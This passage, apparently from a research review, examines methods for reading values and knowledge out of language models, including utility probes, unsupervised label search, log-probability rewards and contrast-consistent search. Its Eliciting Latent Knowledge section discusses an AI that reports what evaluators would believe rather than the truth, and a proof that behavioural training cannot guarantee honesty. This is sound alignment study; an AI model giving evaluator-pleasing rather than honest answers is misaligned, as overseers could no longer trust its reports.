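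Part of this gap may come from the scenarios, since the researchers did not check all of them by hand. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, people's stated values were also only a rough guide to their choices.

A control task doesn't apply here because no probe is trained, and the prompts are short, so their description length would be small. A causal test is missing. It would change the activations behind an answer about family and check whether the ratings of the two actions also change. If they did, the survey answer and the ratings would depend on the same internal state.

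### A model's preferences and other people's

In that study, the model is prompted to choose the option that "best matches your beliefs", so prompts that name no country concern the model's own values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured models' own preferences from their choices. It gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome the model preferred. It asked each question 20 times, half of them with the order of the options reversed.

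They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 92% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. The fit generally improved with more capable models.

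The comparison with the random chooser shows that the preferences are consistent, but not that they resemble anyone's moral views. When asked directly, models may also answer that they do not rank one group's lives above another's, even though the exchange rates implied by their choices favour some groups.

Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, to get a standard closer to people's preferences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions, and on 90.6% after the researchers fine-tuned it on the assembly's preferences. No real citizens took part, so neither figure measures agreement with the public.

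The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from each model's activations. Accuracy was near chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but for one with 70 billion it approached that of the fitted utilities. The main text doesn't specify whether the researchers tested the probes on new outcomes or only on new pairs of familiar ones. The difference matters because a linear probe on the larger model's 8,192-entry activations has more than enough weights to memorize a utility for each of 500 outcomes. A control task that assigned each outcome a random utility would measure how much the probes can memorize.

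The failure on the smallest model doesn't replace that control, because small models choose less consistently, so the probe has less to predict. The main text also reports no causal test of the probes, such as the one Gilg and colleagues ran on Gemma, so it doesn't show whether the directions affect the model's choices.

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tried to extract models' knowledge of real people's preferences. They used seven models to predict voting in six national elections and compared the predictions with representative surveys. For each party, they trained a linear probe to recognise its published positions on political issues. They used the probe to find the parts of the model's feed-forward modules that promote or suppress the party's name, then measured how strongly descriptions of different voters activated those parts. The resulting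 forecasts were often closer to the surveys than forecasts from the model's output probabilities, but the benefit varied by country, party and model.

This design largely avoids the question of whether the knowledge came from the model or the probe. The labels describe what parties stand for, so the probe can't have learned from them how, for example, older voters with little education vote. Ball and colleagues also used selectivity to choose which layers to read. To check for causal effects, they reversed each selected part's contribution and kept the part only if this made the party's name less likely. The check confirms that these parts affect the name, but not that they determine how the model represents voters. Measuring description length would also show how many party statements the probe needs.

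A similar experiment could test moral knowledge. Researchers could train a probe on the published positions of several churches and use it to predict how the churches' members answer a survey. Members often disagree with their church, so the predictions would be poor if the model encoded only the official doctrine.

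## Extracting values without labelled examples

Labelled examples take time to collect, and a probe may learn moral distinctions from them instead of from the model. Some methods don't use them. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of judgements where a pretrained model can predict each from the others. The endogenous reward scores any piece of text directly from the model's next-token predictions. People still supply information to both methods, through the wording of a prompt or through assumptions about the text the model learned from.

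### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and try to mark each one true or false. They score a set of labels D by its mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

The model receives the other claims and their labels as examples in its prompt, followed by claim xᵢ. The score is high if the model gives label yᵢ a high probability. Labels drawn by coin flip take at least 1 bit each on average, because the other labels carry no information about them. Labels that follow a concept the model recognises take much less. The total number of bits resembles a description length, but Bob would already need all the other labels to decode any one of them.

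Marking every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so Wen and colleagues subtract the number of contradictions I(D):

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

The weight α is usually 50. The constraints are simple. "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A", and two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct.

The four claims in the paper's example are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The constraints leave four of the sixteen possible labellings. One favours honesty and cheating and another favours lying and correct code, and these mixtures are hard for the model to predict. The other two are exact opposites, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. The model can choose between these two only by using its understanding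 of the word "harmless".

With 2,000 claims there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so the algorithm looks for a good one by simulated annealing:

1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels.
2. Pick a claim, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
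4. If U has risen, keep the change. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T).
5. Lower the temperature T slightly and return to step 2.

A high temperature lets the search accept some bad steps early on, so it can escape a poor start. The search took two to four steps per claim on average. The researchers then used the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tuned the model on them.

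### Results against human and gold labels

Wen and colleagues tested pretrained Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for maths and the 70-billion version elsewhere. Gold labels are the benchmark's own answers. Fine-tuning on labels from each source gave these accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
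| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the last task, five human annotators reached only about 60%, so the search can find information that the available raters don't have.

On the third task, the closest to human values, training on ICM's labels beat training on human labels by 2.5 points. Each human label in the training data came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes among four people. The result therefore shows that ICM's labels were better than individual opinions for training a model to predict the majority's answer. It doesn't show that the model judges better than people do collectively.

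The researchers also considered whether the models had seen the benchmarks during pretraining. They found this less worrying because the models scored close to chance without examples. But their method assumes that a model can score close to chance on something it has learned, which could include the test answers.

A larger test avoids this problem, because its data were not in the model's pretraining corpus. Wen and colleagues used ICM with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a chat assistant. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. With all 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was still more accurate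 on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

### What "salient to the model" means

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned it. The prompt asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, and they conclude that it can elicit only concepts that are "salient" to the pretrained model.

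Salience has to mean more than ease of decoding. A language model can easily tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", and the instruction "Prefer poems that mention the sun." takes only 272 bits as plain text, so the task complexity given the model is low. But the reader still lacks the information that picks out this concept from all the others that "better" could refer to.

This selection also requires information. Suppose a prompt leaves 1,024 equally plausible rules for which poem is better, and any two of them disagree on about half of the pairs. Picking out the sun rule takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or about ten labelled pairs. A concept is salient in this sense when selecting it takes close to zero bits beyond the prompt. Salience therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, since adding the instruction about the sun would make the rater's preference salient.

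The coherence score can't replace the missing bits, because it rewards labels that share a rule, whether or not anyone wanted that rule. A complete set of sun-based labels might also be highly predictable, since each label would follow the same rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a more dangerous version of the problem, in which a dataset contains features that are more salient to the model than truth and that people can't detect.

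### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether moral concepts are salient enough for ICM to work, using four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Without ICM or examples, the smallest Llama model scored barely above chance and the largest about 75%. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

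On the ETHICS benchmark, the gains varied by type of question. For everyday moral judgements, ICM raised Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%. In the utilitarianism section, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two events, Llama rose only from 52% to 60% and Mistral from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences.

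Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. The question in the sample prompt is "Which statement is more useful?", but the model then has to judge the claim that one statement is "more pleasant". In the example, playing hide-and-seek either makes a little brother giggle or tires him out enough to nap without whining. The first is more pleasant, but the second is arguably more useful. A single direction in an older embedding model had reached 73.7% on this section, so comparing the events can't be very hard in itself. ICM had no labels to correct a misreading, so the mismatch in wording may have greatly reduced its accuracy.

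These benchmarks also leave contested cases largely untested. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, in some cases by requiring four of five annotators to agree.

The third test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". Any answer that denied a right to a group counted as a failure. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the claims on average, chat models on 9.9%, and ICM on 4.1%.

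Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias, but the test suits the algorithm unusually well. Each right has the same correct answer for all 213 groups, and mutual predictability favours uniform labels. ICM might therefore override a model's prejudices here even if the model has no commitment to equality. Testing ICM on claims whose correct answer differs between groups, such as whether children should be free to sign contracts, would show how much of the improvement comes from uniformity.

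Some failures may also be correct descriptions of how a state behaves. For example, a model might mark as false the claim that people from North Korea have the right to leave their own country. Consistent with this, all the models failed less often when the claims said that people "should have" a right.

Alizadeh and colleagues then used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank items, trained a reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training items. The final reward model was 71% to 75% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. A policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with the human-supervised reward model. The main text doesn't identify the judge, which matters because the winning policy was trained with the slightly less accurate reward model.

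### The values of different groups

People disagree about values, so a single set of coherent labels can't represent everyone. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) therefore ran a separate search for each persona, a group whose views the model should predict. For the question of whether women should have equal rights with men, a typical claim was "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". A pretrained model labelled such claims through ICM. The chat version of the same model then used the labelled claims as examples to predict the group's answers to new questions.

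With Llama-3.1-70B, ICM's labels worked about as well as gold labels from the surveys. For the views of American Democrats, Republicans and independents, accuracy was 81.9% with ICM's labels, 81.0% with gold labels and 69.5% with no examples. These are the results for 13 countries, averaged over four test sets:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Random labels | 61.4 |
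| Labels as accurate as ICM's, with the errors placed at random | 67.0 |
| ICM's labels | 71.7 |
| Gold labels | 70.9 |

ICM's labels were only 72% to 89% accurate, depending on the country, yet they worked as well as gold labels when used as examples. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that the coherence of the examples matters more than their accuracy. In their main text, they report that ICM's labels beat equally accurate labels by about eight points, but the averages for the four test sets show a gap of 4.7 points. Wen and colleagues had found a similar advantage on their tasks.

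The comparison may show only that coherent mistakes do less damage than random ones, not that coherent labels describe a group's values well. ICM's mistakes are labels to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and the chat model probably makes many of the same predictions, so these mistakes would hardly change its answers. Random mistakes contradict those predictions, so they can also distort its answers to other questions.

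The method also worked unevenly. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil. With OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of the six models, it made results worse on three of the four datasets.

Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels for each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They chose the questions on which ICM was least confident and ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four labels were chosen at random. Four yes-or-no labels carry at most 4 bits, far too few to teach a model what Nigerians think. More likely, they helped the search choose between labellings that were already coherent under the model, just as ten labels could have picked out the rule about the sun. All these runs used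 one random seed, so chance may account for part of the gain.

### What the prompt, the persona and the constraints supply

Neither study started its search with labels, but both supplied a good deal of other information. The prompts named the concept to look for, such as "clearly wrong" or "a reasonable justification", which provided most of the information needed to select it. A persona's name does the same. "Brazil" is only six letters long, but it directs the search to everything the model has learned about Brazilian opinion, including stereotypes. Mahbub and colleagues accept that the result reflects patterns in text rather than anyone's intentions, and that it may misrepresent countries with little presence online.

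The constraints supply a different kind of information, which rules out useless solutions but doesn't show which response is better. If a dataset contains each comparison in both orders, fixing one label also fixes the other, so 1,000 such pairs have 1,000 free labels instead of 2,000. Without the constraints, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on the task of choosing helpful and harmless responses.

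Even the format of the examples helps. The post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that, on the datasets used by Wen and colleagues, examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many gold-labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about truth or harmlessness, so much of ICM's apparent gain over asking with no examples probably comes from showing a pretrained model what kind of answer to give. In the country experiment, where the reader was a chat model that already gave the right kind of answer, random labels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

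ICM's search may not be necessary either. Anthropic tested a simpler method that prompts the model with its own previous labels over several rounds, and found that it often produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. The post's results hold under idealized conditions, such as a roughly equal number of true and false claims in the training set, and balancing a dataset this way usually requires knowing many of the answers.

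### Reading a reward from next-token predictions

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning and needs neither labels nor a search. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward the agent seems to pursue. Here the behaviour is writing, so a state s is the text so far and an action a is the next token.

The inference rests on the assumption that the writers were near-optimal. More precisely, they chose tokens with higher long-term value more often, but with some randomness:

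π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α), summed over every token b

Here Q(s,a) is the soft Q-value, the total reward expected after choosing a and continuing well, including a bonus for varied choices. The constant α sets how random the choices are.

A language model's last step has the same form, because it applies the softmax function to the tokens' scores, called logits. Fitting Q-values to the writers' choices by maximum likelihood is therefore the same problem as training a model to predict the next token, and the model's logits are the solution. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues had already connected this kind of inverse reinforcement learning to the standard training objective in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Li and colleagues use the connection to read a reward from an already trained model.

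They first define the value of a state:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

The reward for one token is its Q-value minus the value of the state it leads to, s′. This is the inverse soft Bellman formula:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

The softmax formula gives Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), so

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

### The total reward ranks answers by probability

Adding up the rewards for a complete answer of H tokens makes nearly all the values cancel, because each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

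total = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(s₁) − V(s_H+1)

The first state, s₁, is the prompt, so V(s₁) is the same for every answer to it. Li and colleagues set all Q-values to zero at the end of the answer, so the last term is α times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their formula omits this term, but it is also the same for every answer. The total reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt exactly by their log-probability.

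How well this reward measures value depends on the assumption about the writers. If people often answer a question with a convenient lie, the method infers that they wanted to write it and gives the lie a high reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reinforce its own biases in this way. The existence of the reward is also not evidence of moral knowledge, because every network that outputs next-token probabilities has logits, and the same formula gives a reward even for an untrained one.

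The ranking also applies to exact wordings, not to their meanings. Suppose someone asks a model whether to backdate a contract. The model gives a total probability of 60% to "no", spread evenly over 100 wordings, and 40% to "yes", split evenly between two. Each wording of "no" has a probability of 0.6% and each wording of "yes" has 20%, so the reward is higher for both versions of "yes" than for any "no", although the model favours "no" overall.

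Li and colleagues prove that the reward's probability of preferring one answer to another differs from the writers' true probability by at most αHε/2, where ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the bound for α = 1 and answers of H = 100 tokens is informative only if ε is below 0.02, which is extremely demanding for rare tokens.

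The experiments tested a different quantity from the total in the proof, because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight when choosing between two responses. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 3% of the first token's weight. With unequal weights, the values of intermediate states no longer cancel. This makes the quantity partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes that state's value without changing the model's predictions.

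With this weighting, the reward was right on 70.2% of RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the best of the trained reward models compared and 64.6% for asking the same model whether a response was good. It scored 91.2% on safety but 49.4% on the hardest pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is post-trained.

In another test, instructions for four fields, including academia and entertainment, changed the reward. With the academic instructions, the reward agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences but only 52.6% of entertainment preferences. The prompt again supplied much of the information about whose values to use.

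### Rewarding a model for likely text

Reinforcement learning with this reward mainly makes likely answers more likely. Take α = 1 and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result given earlier for such a penalty, q ∝ p₀ exp(R/β), becomes

q(answer) ∝ p₀(answer)^(1 + 1/β)

When the penalty β is 1, an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. Li and colleagues set β to 0.01, which allows far stronger sharpening.

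This can help in maths if the most likely answer is usually correct. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reward, its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. But they report no comparison with a random reward, and Wen and colleagues note that even random rewards improve Qwen models on such benchmarks.

In open-ended writing, the most likely text is often the dullest. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, call this triviality bias. Training with a log-probability reward pushes the model towards stock phrases, because at any single step the policy that maximises the expected log-probability always picks the most likely token. For DeepWriter-8B, a model fine-tuned for writing, this training lowered the score on literature and arts from 70.6 to 69.6, though it improved most other kinds of writing. For moral advice,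 this reward might favour "It depends on the situation" over an answer that deals with the details of a case.

Wang and colleagues correct the bias with a second model. They compare a specialist, fine-tuned on good writing, with the general model it started from, and add a bonus for tokens that the specialist finds more likely:

reward = log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s/π_b)

Here π_s and π_b are the token's probabilities under the specialist and the general model, and k and λ are positive constants. The factor (1 − π_s)^λ shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already almost certain under the specialist. With the correction, DeepWriter's score on literature and arts rose to 74.2. Somebody had to select thousands of examples of good writing to train the specialist, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as free of external supervision. A moral version would need a collection of good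 moral advice, and whoever assembled it would be supplying values.

### Implicit reward models

A related construction also uses a model's log-probabilities as a reward, but it compares them with those of a reference model and trains them on people's preferences. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study this implicit reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x the reward

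β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The reference π_ref is usually the same model before preference training. The implicit reward model, which uses π_ref, was compared with an explicit reward model, which applies a linear function to the representation of the prompt and answer, much like a linear probe. Both started from the same language models and were trained on the same pairs of responses.

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language. On new subjects, such as maths and code, they did about as well or better. According to the analysis of training, rewording affects implicit models more because they learn more about the particular tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. An explicit model learns mainly through the representation,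 which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing.

These findings don't apply directly to the endogenous reward, which uses no preference data or reference model. But that reward also depends on the probability of particular tokens, and it has no denominator to cancel out how common a phrase is.

The missing denominator matters most for answers that a model can classify correctly but rarely generates. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to tell whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. The models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of new cases but never generated a valid route. They could distinguish the routes because training only had to raise a valid route's probability relative to the reference model, however small that probability was. The endogenous reward uses the probability itself,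 so it would rank an excellent answer that the model almost never generates below a mediocre one that it generates often.

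## Whether the cheapest readout is the right one

Measures of decoding difficulty favour readers that are short, fast or quick to learn. They help to establish how much work a model saves, but using them to choose between readouts is riskier, because it assumes that the simplest decoder that fits the labels also recovers what the researcher had in mind. The endogenous reward, for example, needs almost no decoding, but it can give a common lie a high score because it relies on the assumption that writers usually choose the words they value more.

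### One behaviour, many values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what we can infer about a person's values without knowing how rational that person is. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R scores each action in each situation, and p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

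Suppose Ann finds a wallet and returns it. Later a cashier gives her too much change, and she keeps it. Most people would guess that Ann values honesty and didn't notice the extra money, but at least four other pairs fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action for the wallet, overlooks the extra change | Returning +1, keeping −1 | She values honesty and made a mistake with the change |
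| Picks the worse action for the wallet, overlooks the extra change | Returning −1, keeping +1 | She values dishonesty and made a mistake with the wallet |
| Returns wallets and keeps change, whatever the reward | Always 0 | She values nothing |
| Always picks the best action | +1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She values returning wallets and keeping change |
| Always picks the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does |

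The first two rows are equally simple, because the second only swaps "better" for "worse" and +1 for −1. In general, if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Here −p is the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. An AI that served the second reward would help Ann keep other people's wallets.

The full argument against choosing the simplest pair has four premises:

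1. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores its reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
2. Every compatible pair determines the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
3. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the last three pairs in the table, so these degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible.
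4. The correct pair also contains information about which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. The behaviour doesn't supply this information, so the correct pair is longer.

Together, these imply that a search for the simplest pair will select a degenerate pair over the correct one, even with perfect knowledge of what Ann would do in every situation.

The fourth premise is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay. A correct planner would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even change with the order of the questions. Even if the premise is false, simplicity would not separate a reward from its negation.

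Other penalties fail too. A planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces, so penalizing running time doesn't exclude it. Penalizing only the length of the reward favours a reward that is always 0, and penalizing only the length of the planner favours a planner that always picks the best or the worst action. A programming language in which the digit 0 stood for the correct planner and reward would make that pair the shortest, but its designer would already have to know which pair was correct.

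Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Specifying them may not take many bits. Assuming that people don't systematically act against their own values rules out the second and fifth rows of the table. A pretrained model's training data also contains many apologies and expressions of regret, which could help to identify mistakes. But apologies are behaviour too, so using them as evidence requires assuming that people usually mean them.

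Inspecting how someone reaches a decision might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites in this hand and lead to the same action, but the calculations behind them differ. To tell them apart, an observer has to know which internal variable represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, which is another decoding problem. A language model could predict Alice's moves without containing her calculation.

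The ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants predictions, since all five descriptions of Ann predict the same actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a stronger result from economics, that some predictions about how people would behave under changed conditions hold even when the data only partly determine their preferences and beliefs. But conclusions about people's welfare, which are closer to what value extraction needs, can still depend on the assumptions added to the data.

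A standard planner is a helpful assumption only if people roughly fit it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calculates how far someone's behaviour can depart from each common planner before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but people seem to be disproportionately impatient about the near future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that such people's behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best policy for them.

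### What is true and what a person would believe

A researcher with correct labels can still get the wrong readout. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor computes what a camera will show if the AI follows a given plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to predict the video correctly, so the developers train a readout, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

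Two very different reporters could emerge from this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor encodes about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The argument that training may produce the wrong one runs as follows:

1. People can reliably label only the cases they understand.
2. In those cases, people reach the correct conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers.
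3. The labels therefore can't favour the translator. If they include typical human mistakes, they favour the simulator.
4. In cases people don't understand, the two reporters can give opposite answers.

A penalty on length may not solve this, because the translator can be longer than the simulator. The translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor, while the simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning. But a larger predictor may need a longer translation, and the simulator's length doesn't depend on the predictor. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, for example, "the diamond is in the room" could correspond to a very complicated pattern. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits, while the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a large one. The same penalty then selects the translator for the small predictor and the simulator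 for the large one.

With a pretrained language model, a length penalty could favour the simulator from the start, because task complexity doesn't count what the model already contains. A model trained on human text contains a lot of information about what people would say, and the question "What would most people say?" takes only 216 bits as plain text.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can reuse the result, while the simulator has to reason from the video. But finding the result in a huge predictor may also take a lot of computation, and the simulator may need little if the training questions are easy. Very hard questions may not help, because neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether the questions could be chosen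 so that the translator reliably needs less computation than the simulator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, because a reporter that simulates human belief normally has to wait for the finished video. In its counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor can already tell what people will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict human belief will answer "safe", even if the diamond is then stolen.

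The same problem can affect moral verdicts. Suppose a doctor forges a consent form, and a panel that sees only the form approves of the treatment. The model has also read emails in which the patient refused. A readout trained on the panel's verdicts could either use the refusal or predict that the panel will approve. How easily it could learn to do each depends on how the model encodes the emails and the panel's habits.

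The simulator goes wrong here because the panel has the wrong facts. If wrongness is what an informed panel would condemn, predicting human judgement is the correct method, and the two reporters could be combined. The translator would report that the form was forged, and the simulator would predict the panel's verdict given that fact. Christiano and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement, with people evaluating possible futures using honest answers to mundane questions. They set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. But if an informed panel can still be wrong about morality, the readout would have to find something other than predicted human judgement, and the panel's labels wouldn't identify it.

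*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy with feedback based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that evaluators would accept. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. The developers can check its answers about the measurements but not about sunshine. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine the agent's internal computation.

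*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make honest answers more likely by training a model with evaluators of different quality and telling it the quality each time. After training, the model answers as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. A version for moral questions could use both hurried individuals and panels with the complete file as evaluators, but nobody could check whether the model generalizes correctly from the best panel to an ideal judge.

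### Searching activations for consistent answers

In 2022, some researchers hoped to find truth in a model's activations without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the method works as follows:

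1. Write one version of the text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, to remove the effect of the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

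The first term penalizes probabilities that don't sum to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both probabilities are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy didn't fall. But the loss doesn't determine which side means "yes", because swapping true and false gives another consistent set of answers. Ann's reward and its negation are ambiguous in the same way. Burns and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by reporting whichever labelling was more accurate.

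Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives a loss of zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe that detects whether a question has an even number of letters would therefore be optimal.

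This also happened in practice. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the language model Chinchilla, CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the content of the review. Simpler methods that only look for the largest differences between activations made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and expect later methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most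 prominent feature may not be knowledge.

Many prominent features of moral claims, such as legality, popularity or a narrator's approval, could satisfy the same loss, and internal coherence maximization depends on its prompt to select one.

Some models seem to represent truth separately from common belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to detect true statements and another to distinguish false statements that people of a past era believed from those they did not. The two probes learned directions that were almost at right angles, so a reader could choose the wrong one even though the model encodes both. The truth probe may itself track how plausible a statement sounds.

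### Values and surface features

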